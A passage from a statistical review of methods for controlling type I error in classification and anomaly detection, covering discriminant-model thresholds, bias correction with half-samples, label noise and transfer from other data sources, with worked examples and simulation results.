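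Another idea is to randomise the p-value so that it has no minimum. With ten calibration cases the smallest p-value is 1/11, or 9.1%, so a test at the 5% level never flags a case. A randomised p-value for a case that outscores all ten is uniform between 0 and 9.1%, so the test flags the case 55% of the time. The type I error then averages exactly 5%, but it varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, conclude that randomising can produce extra detections but does not generally replace a larger calibration sample. They also show that giving the smallest random draws to the highest scores can invalidate even a single p-value.

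### Average or conditional

The main argument for a conditional guarantee is that most users have only one calibration sample. For this reason, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee. Bates and colleagues share the concern but leave the choice to practitioners, who must weigh the added assurance against the anomalies they would miss.

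The average guarantee also needs a weaker assumption. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains, it requires only exchangeable data, whereas Bates and colleagues' conditional bounds require independent data. In the earlier example of 100 readings repeated ten times each, the umbrella algorithm's violation rate rose to 26%, but a conformal test at the 5% level still flags 4.95% of new, independent normal readings on average.

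Much of the power loss in these experiments comes from covering all levels at once, which is a separate choice from conditioning on the calibration sample. A user who fixes a type I limit in advance can avoid that part of the loss by using the pointwise threshold. The simultaneous bound is worth the lost power when the user wants to choose the level after seeing the data, or needs an FDR guarantee for one particular calibration sample.

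## Learning the score and the threshold from the same data

The umbrella algorithm sets its threshold using class 0 cases held out from training, but medical studies often have too few patients to hold any out. Most studies in this section label the patients class 0, so a type I error means failing to detect a patient.

Using the same patients to learn the score and set the threshold distorts the threshold. Training moves the scores of the class 0 cases in the sample away from those of class 1, and new class 0 patients aren't separated as well. Wang and colleagues see no way to describe how the threshold depends on the learned score for an arbitrary training method, so they assume a model of the data. Huang makes weaker assumptions about the data but considers only linear classifiers, and estimates the distortion from the sample.

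### A threshold from a bell-curve model

The model is linear discriminant analysis. Features follow a multivariate bell curve in each class, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which holds the features' variances and covariances. The score is a weighted sum a·x, and the best weights are a = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). For any fixed weights, class 0 scores follow a bell curve with mean a·μ₀ and variance aᵀΣa. The threshold

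a·μ₀ + z × √(aᵀΣa)

therefore has a type I error of exactly α, where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%).

The learner knows neither μ₀ nor Σ, and a threshold computed from plain estimates would be too low about half the time. In the parametric classifier they published in 2020, Tong and colleagues replace both unknown parts with upper bounds. They still split class 0, training the weights on one part and scoring the n cases in the other. For the mean they use the textbook confidence bound

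a·μ₀ ≤ W̄ + t × S/√n

where W̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the held-out scores, and t is the value that Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ.

For the variance, they use the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the highest variance a weighted sum of the features can have when the squared weights add up to 1. They bound it from above by the largest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix divided by slightly less than (1 − √(d/(N − 2)))², where d is the number of features and N is the number of training cases from both classes.

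The type I error is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ minus a term that shrinks faster than any power of N. The proof assumes the bell-curve model and fewer features than training cases, and it applies only when N exceeds some unspecified size. There is no minimum number of held-out cases beyond the two needed to compute S.

The variance bound can be very loose. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the score is their difference. The score's variance is 1, but the eigenvalue bound gives 3. Even if the learner knew Σ and μ₀, the threshold would be 2.85 standard deviations above the class 0 mean instead of 1.645, and the type I error would be 0.2% instead of 5%.

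Sampling error loosens it further. In Wang and colleagues' simulation with 50 cases per class and three uncorrelated features, the division alone raises the estimated standard deviation by 36%. The 2020 classifier had an average type I error of 0.4% against a limit of 5%, and misclassified 76% of class 1.

A better bound was available because, given the weights, the held-out scores are a sample from a single normal distribution. Such a sample has an exact upper tolerance limit, W̄ + kS, where W̄ and S are its mean and standard deviation. With 25 held-out cases, a 5% limit on type I error and a 10% allowed chance of exceeding it, k is about 2.13. In the same simulation, this threshold would typically miss 52% of class 1 with the best weights, and somewhat more with trained weights.

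The eigenvalue bound does less harm when the score uses few features, because Tong and colleagues apply it only to features with non-zero weights. In a simulation with 200 cases per class and 1,000 features, of which the oracle used three, their classifier missed 22% of class 1, and the umbrella algorithm with the same kind of score missed 19%.

They also tried both thresholds on gene data from 118 breast cancer patients, 75 of them in class 0. Training on two thirds of the patients left 25 class 0 cases for the threshold. With a 10% tolerance, the umbrella algorithm could not run at any of the limits they tried below 9%. The parametric classifier ran at 5% but missed 66% of class 1. At 9%, it missed 54% and the umbrella algorithm missed 45%. Tong and colleagues recommend the umbrella algorithm when there are enough class 0 cases and the score depends on more than a few features.

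### Using every class 0 case twice

Wang and colleagues' classifier, eLDA, keeps the discriminant model but trains the weights and sets the threshold with the whole sample. They also give a simpler version for a small, fixed number of features, whose threshold is

W̄ + s × [z + z_δ × √(1/n₀ + z²/(2N))]

Here W̄ is the average score of all n₀ class 0 training cases, and s is the score's standard deviation, estimated from all N cases in both classes. A standard normal variable exceeds z_δ with probability δ. Under the square root, 1/n₀ accounts for uncertainty about the mean, and z²/(2N) accounts for uncertainty about the standard deviation. In the simulation with 50 cases per class, the formula gives a threshold 1.88 standard deviations above the class 0 average, which corresponds to a type I error of 3.0%. The full eLDA, which missed 45% of class 1 in the earlier comparison with the umbrella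 algorithm, had an average type I error of 3.1%.

With more features, the weights fit more of the chance patterns in the sample. Let r be the number of features divided by N. Wang and colleagues show that s, the standard deviation of the score estimated from the training data, is about 1 − r times the true value. The average class 0 training score is also too low. The full eLDA divides s by 1 − r, raises the average by d/(n₀(1 − r)) and adjusts the safety margin.

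These corrections matter even when cases far outnumber features. In a simulation with 30 features, 125 cases per class and a 10% limit on type I error, a threshold with neither the corrections nor the safety margin would have a type I error of about 15%. The simpler version, which has the margin but not the corrections, exceeded the limit in 82% of 1,000 repetitions, although the tolerance was 10% of repetitions. The full eLDA exceeded it in 8%. With three features and between 20 and 1,000 cases per class, eLDA exceeded the limit in 8% to 11% of repetitions.

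By the theorem behind eLDA, the type I error is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, minus a term of roughly C/√N. The constant C is unknown, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a violation rate for any particular sample size. The proof assumes the discriminant model, fewer features than cases, class sizes that grow in proportion, and some minimum separation between the classes. It doesn't assume that only a few features matter.

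If r shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the type II error approaches the oracle's. If r stays positive, a gap between the two errors remains unless the classes also move ever further apart. Suppose the class means are two standard deviations apart along the best direction, as in the running example, the classes are equally large, and there are half as many features as cases. The estimated weights then separate the classes by only about 1.15 standard deviations. At a 5% limit, even a perfectly placed threshold misses 69% of class 1, while the oracle misses 36%.

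The bell-curve assumption is harder to check than the number of features. Wang and colleagues simulated features with heavier tails (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom), again with a 10% limit and a 10% tolerance. The violation rate fell from 7.5% with 20 cases per class to zero with 1,000. As the sample grew, most versions of the umbrella algorithm came to have a lower type II error than eLDA.

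This result is reassuring only for limits near 10%. With unlimited data, a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean gives a type I error of 7.2% under this distribution, which is below the 10% limit. For a 1% limit, the threshold under the model is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, where the type I error is 1.5%, so with enough data eLDA would exceed the limit almost every time. The same would happen for any limit below about 2.5%.

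On real data, eLDA was most useful when there was too little data for the umbrella algorithm to run. In a network intrusion data set, Wang and colleagues made brute-force attacks class 0, the reverse of the usual convention in anomaly detection. They limited the type I error, here the share of attacks missed, to 5% and allowed a 20% chance of exceeding that limit. With about 39 attacks to train on, the umbrella algorithm had too few to split evenly between learning the score and setting the threshold. eLDA flagged 2.2% of benign traffic as attacks and had a violation rate of 10%. With twice as much data, the umbrella algorithm could run and flagged no benign traffic, while eLDA still flagged 1.8%.

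The lung cancer data with 31 mesothelioma patients are less informative. At a 1% limit and a 5% tolerance, eLDA misclassified 10% of the adenocarcinoma patients and exceeded the limit in 3 of 100 random splits. But each test set had only about nine mesothelioma patients, and a classifier with a type I error of 5% would get all nine right 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues also used the same training data to pick the 40 genes that differed most clearly between the classes, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

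### Discriminant scores for arrays

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the discriminant model to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several dimensions. They convert molecules into stacks of images that describe their structure and look for harmful or biologically active compounds, which they make class 0. An ordinary linear score for a 15 × 15 × 15 array needs 3,375 weights, one for each entry. They instead build the weights from a small core array and one matrix per dimension. In their simulations the core is 4 × 6 × 3, so about 267 numbers describe all the weights. They prove that the type II error approaches the oracle's under this model, and they offer a neural network score for data that don't follow it.

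They contribute a better score for this kind of data, but they still set the threshold by holding out half of class 0 and running the umbrella algorithm, so scarce data remain a problem. One of their data sets has 125 strongly mutagenic compounds. A 3% limit with a 5% tolerance would require 99 held-out compounds, so they set the tolerance at 40% or 50% instead. At the 40% tolerance, the classifier labelled 85% of the weakly mutagenic compounds as strongly mutagenic.

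### Why the best rule on the sample looks too good

Huang drops the discriminant model and searches directly for the linear rule with the highest specificity among those that reach the target sensitivity on the training data. With patients as class 0, a target of 95% sensitivity is a 5% limit on type I error.

The selected rule meets the target on the training data by construction, but it does worse on new patients. Huang simulated 100 patients and 100 controls with six biomarkers, three of them useless, under four distributions. Average sensitivity on new patients was between 89% and 90%, so the average type I error was about twice the limit. Exceeding the limit raised specificity. In the simplest scenario, specificity averaged 56%, compared with 47% for the oracle, which meets the limit.

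Huang attributes the shortfall to over-optimism. The search considers many possible weightings and tends to find one that fits chance patterns in the sample, in both classes. As a result, patients in the training sample score lower than new patients will, and the threshold ends up too low.

Huang proves that this bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). A rough argument explains the exponent. Suppose a rule's weights differ from the best ones by a small amount e. Its true performance is worse by order e², because performance is flat at its peak. The two rules disagree only on a share of cases of order e, so chance affects the comparison by about √(e/n). Chance can outweigh the true difference until e² exceeds √(e/n), at e of about n^(−1/3). The search therefore inflates measured performance by order e², or n^(−2/3).

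The simulated averages follow this rate closely. The next table covers six biomarkers in the simplest scenario. Its fourth column scales the shortfall at 100 patients by n^(−2/3).

| Patients (and controls) | Average sensitivity | Shortfall from 95% | Shortfall predicted by the rate | Average sensitivity after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.4% | 5.6 points | – | 94.0% |
| 200 | 91.6% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 94.2% |
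| 300 | 92.5% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 94.7% |
| 400 | 92.9% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 94.6% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 94.8% |

### Correcting the threshold with half-samples

The correction keeps the weights learned from the full sample and moves only the threshold.

1. Split each class at random into two halves.
2. In each half, search for the best weights and record the threshold that reaches the target sensitivity in that same half.
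3. Keep those weights, and find the threshold that reaches the target among the patients in the other half.
4. Repeat with new splits (Huang uses 16) and average each kind of threshold.
5. Subtract the average from step 3 from the average from step 2, multiply the difference by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, and subtract the result from the full-sample threshold.

The patients in the other half did not influence the weights, so the threshold computed from them doesn't have this bias. The difference between the averages estimates the bias at half the sample size, and the factor 0.63 converts that estimate to the full size. The same-half threshold tends to be too low, so the difference is usually negative and the correction raises the threshold. Every patient still contributes to the final weights.

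Across all four distributions, with three or six biomarkers and 100 to 500 patients, average sensitivity after correction was between 93.9% and 94.9%, just below the 95% target. Huang uses the same half-splits to predict specificity without a test set. The predictions were close to the true averages, and the nominal 95% lower bounds held in 93% to 97% of repetitions.

So far the target is met only on average. To meet it with high probability, Huang also requires a higher sensitivity in the training sample. For at least 90% sensitivity with probability 0.9, the number of correctly classified patients must reach the 90% quantile of a binomial distribution with n₀ trials and success probability 0.9, which is 185 for 200 patients.

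Rounding makes this number slightly too low. Even if the weights had been chosen in advance, requiring 185 of 200 would meet the target with a probability of only about 86%. Requiring 186, as the umbrella algorithm would for 200 held-out patients, raises this to about 91%. The rounding probably explains why, in Huang's results, the corrected method met the target in 83% to 86% of repetitions with 200 patients but in 88% to 93% at every other sample size.

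### How often the methods met the target

Huang compared three methods on this target, with 1,000 repetitions for each setting. The controls' biomarkers were independent and standard normal. The table gives the share of repetitions in which sensitivity was at least 90%, as a range over the sample sizes and numbers of biomarkers.

| Distribution of patients' biomarkers | eLDA | Binomial adjustment only | Adjustment and correction |
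|---|---|---|---|
| Same variances as controls, independent | 77–82% | 64–86% | 83–93% |
| Unequal variances, independent | 84–94% | 61–85% | 84–92% |
| Unequal variances, correlated | 17–52% | 64–84% | 83–91% |
| Two cancer subtypes | 34–56% | 61–84% | 84–91% |

The discriminant model is correct only in the first row. In the third row, eLDA's success rate fell from 52% with 100 patients to 17% with 500. The patients' scores vary more than the controls', but eLDA pools the two groups to estimate a single spread. For an equally weighted sum of three biomarkers, the pooled standard deviation is 15% too small for the patients, which would raise the type I error to about 14% when the limit is 10%. More data reduce eLDA's safety margin but don't correct the underestimated spread, so violations become more frequent.

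The first row implies that eLDA has a violation rate of 18% to 23% when its own model holds, but Wang and colleagues found 8% to 11% at the same limit and tolerance. Huang doesn't explain the gap, which persists at 500 patients, where eLDA's approximations should be accurate. The failures in the third and fourth rows are better evidence against eLDA because they have a clear cause.

The corrected method's guarantee is only asymptotic, with no proven bound on the violation rate at any finite sample size. As the sample grows, the probability of meeting the target converges to 0.9 if the distributions are smooth near the boundary and one set of weights is clearly best. Huang proves the same limit for the uncorrected method, so the evidence that the correction brings the success rate closer to 0.9 comes from simulations.

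Convergence is also slow without the correction. The bias shrinks as n^(−2/3) and the random error as n^(−1/2), so their ratio shrinks only as n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much data. With six biomarkers and 500 patients, the uncorrected method still met the target in only 74% to 77% of repetitions.

The comparison leaves out the umbrella algorithm, which could have run in every setting because this target needs only 22 held-out patients. A rough calculation for the first distribution suggests that if the algorithm held out half of the patients and had perfect weights, its typical specificity would be about 39% with 100 patients and 55% with 500. With three biomarkers, Huang's corrected method averaged 48.5% and 56%. Using every patient to learn both the weights and the threshold therefore seems to raise specificity substantially in small samples but only slightly in larger ones,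 where the umbrella algorithm's exact guarantee sacrifices almost no specificity.

Huang's data on the 64 breast cancer patients and 52 controls are a small sample of this kind. The score combines glucose, resistin, age and body mass index. For 95% sensitivity on average, the correction lowered the threshold from 2.290 to 2.259. High scores indicate cancer here, so a lower threshold misses fewer patients. The specificity estimate is 38%, with a 95% lower bound of 27%, and the lower bound on sensitivity is 88%. All of these figures come from the training data, and Huang had no separate patients to test them on.

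## Normal samples that are mislabelled or drawn from another source

All the guarantees so far assume that the class 0 sample comes from the same distribution as the class 0 cases the classifier will classify later. Wrong labels can violate this assumption. *Asymmetric Error Control Under Imperfect Supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are incorrect. The assumption can also fail when a user borrows data from another site, machine or group of people.

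### Anomalies hidden among the normal cases

Suppose a share π of the cases labelled normal are really anomalies. For any threshold,

share of the sample flagged = (1 − π) × (type I error) + π × (share of hidden anomalies flagged)

The user sees only the total on the left and sets the threshold to keep it at 5%. Anomalies usually score high, so the hidden ones use up part of the 5%, and the threshold has to rise. The table shows the effect in the running example with unlimited data.

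| Hidden anomalies in the normal sample | Threshold | True type I error | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.4% | 38% |
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.5% | 48% |
| 15% | 2.52 | 0.6% | 70% |

The last row is an example from Yao and colleagues. They drew 1,000 contaminated samples at each of four sizes, from 200 to 2,000 cases, and set thresholds with the ordinary umbrella algorithm. The true type I errors were all far below 5%, and the type II errors were very high.

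Physicists who search for new particles face the same problem, because signal events can end up in the control region meant to contain only background. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) assumes that a signal event is at least as likely as a background event to exceed any given score. We can then pair every contaminated draw with a clean draw that scores no higher. Contamination can therefore raise a conformal p-value but never lower it, so the search can lose sensitivity but still controls its type I error.

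The limit breaks when hidden anomalies score lower than normal cases. Solving the equation above for the type I error gives

type I error = (α − π × share of hidden anomalies flagged) / (1 − π)

The type I error exceeds α exactly when the threshold flags less than a fraction α of the hidden anomalies, so that the detector does worse on them than flagging cases at random. This happens with the anomalies clustered tightly around a score of 1 in an earlier example. With a 5% limit, the type I error is 5.3% if they make up 5% of the normal sample and 5.9% if they make up 15%.

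The type I error can't exceed α/(1 − π), so the excess over the limit is small when π is small, but violations can still become much more common. With 1,000 held-out cases and α and δ at 5%, the umbrella algorithm has a violation rate of 4.4% on clean data and about 9% if 5% of the held-out cases are anomalies with low scores.

How far hidden anomalies raise the threshold depends on which ones end up among the normal cases. Labellers are more likely to miss anomalies that look normal, and these raise the threshold less than the table suggests.

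### Adjusting the threshold for label noise

Yao and colleagues correct the threshold and leave the labels unchanged. Let m₀ be the share of cases labelled normal that are actually normal, and m₁ the share of cases labelled anomalous that are actually normal. They assume that mislabelled cases are typical of their true class, and that m₀ is greater than m₁.

Write F̃₀(c) and F̃₁(c) for the shares of labelled-normal and labelled-anomalous cases that score at most c. For a threshold at c,

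observed type I error − true type I error = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × [F̃₀(c) − F̃₁(c)]

The formula holds because the observed type I error exceeds the true one by (1 − m₀) times the true gap between the classes, and label noise multiplies that gap by (m₀ − m₁). The user can estimate the bracketed term from noisy data and needs outside knowledge only for m₀ and m₁.

In the running example with m₀ = 0.85 and m₁ = 0.15, a threshold of 1.645 flags 13.8% of the cases labelled normal and 55.0% of those labelled anomalous. Multiplying the 41.2-point gap by the factor in front of the bracket, 0.15/0.70 or 0.214, gives a correction of 8.8 points. Subtracting this from 13.8% gives the true type I error of 5.0%.

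The label-noise-adjusted umbrella algorithm has five steps.

1. Split the labelled-normal cases into three equal parts and the labelled anomalies into two.
2. Train the score on one part of each.
3. Score the second normal part and sort the scores. For each rank, calculate the level that the observed type I error stays below with probability 1 − δ.
4. Use the remaining part of each class to estimate the correction at each of these scores. Replace any negative estimate with zero.
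5. Choose the lowest rank at which the level from step 3 minus the correction is at most α.

If the user enters m₀ = 1 and m₁ = 0, the correction is zero and the algorithm uses the ordinary rule to choose the rank. It still needs 59 cases in the second normal part when α and δ are both 5%, so it needs 177 labelled-normal cases in all.

The proof bounds the violation rate by δ plus several terms that vanish as the samples grow. It requires the user to aim for a limit slightly below α, to allow for error in the estimated correction. If 5% of each class is mislabelled and the user aims one percentage point below α, each subsample used to estimate the correction needs about 1,300 cases to bring its own term below 1%. With 15% mislabelled, each needs about 19,500. Yao and colleagues recommend not lowering the limit in practice, because lowering it very slightly barely changed their results. But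 the bound is uninformative without that margin, so the support for their recommended version comes from simulations.

The simulations used three Gaussian features and a linear discriminant score, with α and δ both set to 5%. The next table shows the results for 2,000 cases with each label. The oracle for these distributions has a type II error of 28%.

| Mislabelled in each class | Violation rate, ordinary | Violation rate, adjusted | Type II error, ordinary | Type II error, adjusted |
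|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5.3% | 49% | 35% |
| 10% | 0% | 4.6% | 65% | 37% |

With 200 cases per label and 5% mislabelled, the adjustment lowers the type II error only from 71% to 69%. A third of 200 is about 67, barely above the minimum of 59, so there is little room to lower the threshold.

In practice nobody knows m₀ and m₁ exactly. Yao and colleagues ask domain experts for cautious estimates that understate the noise. They tested incorrect values in the same setting, with 5% of each class mislabelled and α and δ at 10%.

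| Noise level given to the algorithm | Violation rate, 200 cases per label | Violation rate, 2,000 cases per label | Type II error, 2,000 cases per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary algorithm) | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

Understating the noise level gives up part of the gain, but the limit on type I error still holds. Overstating it causes violations, which become more frequent with more data. With a stated level of 7%, the algorithm subtracts about 1.7 points too much, so with unlimited data the type I error would settle near 11.7%, above the 10% limit.

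Estimating the noise from the data doesn't solve this. Yao and colleagues found that even unbiased estimates fail to keep the violation rate under δ, because they often overstate the noise. General-purpose methods for noisy labels did worse because they don't take α or δ as inputs. With one of them, T-revision, the type I error exceeded the 10% limit in 62% to 71% of repetitions.

Another test of the algorithm used 4,601 emails, with legitimate messages as class 0. The training data was a fifth of the emails, with 3.2% of the legitimate labels and 7.8% of the spam labels flipped so that 5% of the emails under each label were mislabelled. With α and δ at 10% and a random forest, the ordinary algorithm never exceeded the limit and missed 15.2% of spam. The adjusted version exceeded it in 8.0% of repetitions and missed 12.0%. For penalised logistic regression, the adjustment cut missed spam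 from 27.2% to 20.5%. When the noise was overstated by two percentage points, the adjusted version exceeded the limit in 22% to 24% of repetitions for all four training methods.

### Checking the most suspicious cases

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* introduces Label-Trim, a method that uses some correct labels instead of a known noise level. The calibration sample initially contains some anomalies. A person checks the cases that look most like anomalies, up to a fixed number, and discards only those that turn out to be anomalies. The method then computes ordinary conformal p-values from the remaining cases.

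The highest scores are the ones to check because anomalies that score below the threshold hardly affect it. The table gives approximate results for a test at the 5% level in the running example, with 1,000 calibration cases, 50 of them hidden anomalies.

| Treatment of the calibration sample | Type I error | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 2.5% | 48% |
| Check the 50 highest scores, discard the anomalies | 4.6% | 38% |
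| Check the 100 highest scores, discard the anomalies | 5.1% | 36% |
| Discard the 50 highest scores without checking | 6.6% | 31% |

Checking 100 cases finds about 35 of the 50 anomalies and restores nearly all the lost detections. The type I error is then slightly above 5%, because the 15 anomalies left in the sample all have low scores. Discarding the highest scores without checking also removes about 24 genuine normal cases, which lowers the threshold too far.

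*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection* supports the method with a theoretical analysis of how much cleaning can raise the type I error. In its experiments on the Shuttle data and images, with 1%, 3% and 5% contamination, ordinary conformal tests were conservative, and Label-Trim caught more anomalies while still controlling the type I error. As with other conformal tests, this control holds on average over calibration samples. A user who wants a strict limit for a particular sample would have to apply a cautious rank to the cleaned sample, and the few low-scoring anomalies left after cleaning would slightly raise the violation rate.

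### Estimating the noise from the data

*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) presents a method that needs neither expert figures nor extra labels. The paper first shows why this requires an assumption about the distributions. A sample labelled normal might be 85% N(0,1) and 15% N(2,1) either because the N(2,1) cases are mislabelled or because normal cases follow that mixture. The data look the same either way, but the right threshold for a 5% limit on type I error is 1.645 under the first explanation and 2.52 under the second.

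Their assumption concerns the likelihood ratio:

p₁(x)/p₀(x) = exp(γ + β·g(x))

Here g(x) is a set of features the user picks, often just x, and γ and β are unknown. The density p₀ can have any shape. The running example fits this model, since its ratio is e^(2x−2).

With clean labels, the ratio in the running example keeps rising with the score. If 15% of each class is mislabelled, the ratio between the labelled classes levels off at 0.85/0.15 (about 5.7) for high scores and at 0.15/0.85 (about 0.18) for low ones. These two levels determine m₀ and m₁.

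The method estimates everything together by alternating between two steps. Given the current estimates, it calculates the probability that each training case is truly normal. It then uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the noise and the class frequencies and to refit a logistic regression. Each round never lowers the likelihood, but the process can stop at a local maximum, so Zhang and colleagues recommend several starting points. To set the threshold, the method estimates the type I error by weighting each flagged training case by its probability of being normal.

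The resulting control is only asymptotic, with no bound on the violation rate at any given sample size. The type I error is at most α plus a random term of order 1/√n. In simulations with Yao and colleagues' bell-curve features, 5% of each class mislabelled and a 5% limit on type I error, the method's type I error averaged 5.0% to 5.1% and its type II error was 28%, the same as the oracle's. The adjusted umbrella algorithm, given the true noise levels, had average type I errors of 2.7% to 3.9% and type II errors of 32% to 40%. But an average at the limit implies that roughly half of the classifiers exceed it, so much of the method's advantage in type II error comes from its weaker guarantee.

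The method also depends on its model. When the features had heavier tails, the average type I error was 6.2% with 1,000 cases per label and 6.0% with 5,000. Zhang and colleagues call these errors acceptable, but they might be too large for a user who needs a 5% limit.

They also report that the adjusted umbrella algorithm does no better than ignoring the noise when it has only bounds on m₀ and m₁. This comparison is uninformative because the bounds they give the algorithm, as printed, always equal 1 and 0, which means no noise. In Yao and colleagues' own test, the algorithm still cut the type II error from 26.8% to 23.0% with bounds that were two points off.

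Zhang and colleagues suggest pairing their estimates with the umbrella algorithm to get its stronger guarantee. But Yao and colleagues found that unbiased noise estimates don't keep the violation rate under δ, so a cautious version would have to shift the estimates towards less noise by an amount that reflects their uncertainty.

### Borrowing anomalies

A user with plenty of normal data but few anomalies may be able to get anomalies from elsewhere. For example, a weather service may have recorded only 50 days of heavy rain at one location (the target) but 2,500 at another (the source). *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) derives the best achievable rates for this problem but gives no practical algorithm. Kalan and colleagues published one in January 2025. It assumes that normal cases have the same distribution in the source and the target, so only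 the anomalies differ.

Source anomalies can be useful even when they differ substantially from target anomalies. Suppose normal scores follow N(0,1), target anomalies N(2,1) and source anomalies N(4,1). The likelihood ratio rises with the score in both problems, so under a 5% limit on type I error the best threshold is 1.645 for both. A classifier that minimised total error when the classes were equally common would put the threshold at 1 for the target and 2 for the source.

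The procedure first finds the classifier that does best on the target anomalies within a relaxed type I limit. It then keeps every classifier that meets this limit and does almost as well on the target anomalies, within a margin proportional to 1/√n_T, where n_T is the number of target anomalies. From these it picks the one that does best on the source anomalies. A misleading source can do little harm, because every classifier kept is already close to the best for the target. If the source is helpful, the procedure can use it to choose a good classifier from among those that the few target anomalies cannot separate.

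How much the source helps depends on the transfer exponent, ρ. Let h_S be the best classifier for the source under the limit. For any other classifier that roughly meets the limit, compare its type II error with that of h_S on source anomalies and on target anomalies, and call the two differences the source excess and the target excess, counting negative values as zero. Then ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant c,

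(target excess)^ρ ≤ c × (source excess)

Suppose c = 1 and a classifier is within one percentage point of h_S on the source. It is then guaranteed to be within one point of h_S on the target if ρ = 1, but only within ten points if ρ = 2.

With n_S source anomalies, the bound on the excess type II error is the smaller of two quantities:

- a constant times n_S^(−1/(2ρ)), plus 4Δ
- a constant divided by √n_T

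Δ is how much worse h_S does on the target than the target's best classifier. Halving the n_S term takes four times as many source anomalies when ρ is 1 and 16 times as many when ρ is 2, but no amount of source data removes Δ. The second quantity is, up to a constant, the bound given by the target anomalies alone. The errors in these bounds are averages of a surrogate loss, as in Rigollet and Tong's method.

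The guarantee limits the type I error to α + ε₀ rather than α, where the margin ε₀ shrinks as 1/√n₀ with the number of normal cases, n₀. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The constants are large, so with the hinge loss, scores between −1 and 1, and a δ of 5%, the margin is at least 17 percentage points for 4,000 normal cases. Kalan and colleagues set ε₀ to one percentage point by hand in their experiments.

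A second theorem assumes that averages of candidate classifiers are also candidates. It measures Δ against the target's best classifier at α instead of α + ε₀, but adds a term of order 1/√n₀ that Kalan and colleagues call negligible. With the same loss and a 5% limit, reducing that term to 0.1 would take more than a billion normal cases.

### From the procedure to an algorithm

In practice, the algorithm tries about a dozen weights on the source anomalies, from 0 to 100. For each one, it trains a classifier, tuning the weight on normal cases to the limit as described earlier. It discards classifiers whose miss rate on the target anomalies exceeds the lowest one by more than 0.5/√n_T. With 50 target anomalies, this margin is 7 percentage points, about the standard error of a 30% miss rate. It returns the remaining classifier that misses the fewest source anomalies.

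Kalan and colleagues compared it with training on only the target anomalies, only the source anomalies, and both pooled. The table shows average type II errors over ten runs with 50 target and 2,500 source anomalies. The type I error limit was 10% for the loan data and 5% for the rest.

| Data | Transfer algorithm | Target only | Source only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, first pair of locations | 26% | 29% | 40% | 39% |
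| Heavy rain, second pair | 18% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| Heavy rain, US and Africa | 37% | 40% | 70% | 72% |
| Late loan payments, younger and older borrowers | 57% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulated, identical anomalies | 45% | 60% | 42% | 42% |

In the third row, the source is misleading because rain in Africa and the US has little in common. Training on the source alone missed 70% of heavy rain, but the transfer algorithm did no worse than training on target data alone. In the last row, the source matches the target perfectly, so treating source data as target data works best. The oracle there misses about 38%, so the transfer algorithm gets most of the available gain without using the fact that source and target match.

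The loan result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. With a 10% limit, flagging borrowers at random would miss 90% of those it should catch. Neither source nor target data alone did much better than that, but combining them missed only 57%. Part of the gain may come from having a dozen trained networks to choose from. On the first heavy-rain pair, the three-point gain over target data alone is within the spread between runs.

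### When the normal cases differ too

Normal cases also often differ between sites, so limiting the type I error on the source doesn't guarantee the same limit on the target. If target normal scores follow N(0,1) and source normal scores follow N(−0.5,1), a threshold that flags 5% of source normal cases flags 12.6% of target ones. If the source scores follow N(0.5,1) instead, a threshold set the same way flags only 1.6% of target normal cases and misses 56% of the running example's anomalies. To flag 5% of the target's normal cases, the user would have to allow 12.6% of this second source's normal cases to be flagged.

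Nobody knows the matching source limit in advance, so the procedure Kalan and colleagues published in November 2025 finds one from the data in three stages.

1. Using target data only, keep the classifiers that pass a relaxed type I test. Discard those whose type II error is well above that of the best classifier under a tightened type I limit.
2. Start with a source limit of α and raise it until at least one of the remaining classifiers meets it. Keep the classifiers that meet it.
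3. Among these, find the classifiers that are nearly the best on source anomalies and those that are nearly the best on target anomalies. If any classifier is in both groups, return one of them. Otherwise return the one that does best on target anomalies.

Suppose that, in the running example, thresholds from 1.2 to 1.9 remain after the first stage uses the few target cases, and that the source has plenty of normal cases that follow N(0.5,1). A threshold of 1.2 flags 24% of these source cases, and a threshold of 1.9 flags 8%. The source limit therefore rises from 5% to about 8%, and only thresholds near 1.9 remain. Their type I error on the target is about 3%, compared with 11.5% at 1.2. The type II condition in the first stage is essential because a classifier that never flags anything would otherwise meet the source limit immediately.

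The procedure doesn't consider source limits below α. If normal cases score lower in the source than in the target, as with N(−0.5,1), the matching source limit is 1.6%, which is too low to be considered. The source data then can't rule out classifiers that flag too many normal target cases, so the type I bound depends mainly on the target data.

Every classifier that survives the first stage already satisfies the guarantees that target data alone would give, up to constants, so a poor source can't make those guarantees much worse. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the type I error is at most the smaller of

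- α plus a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of target normal cases
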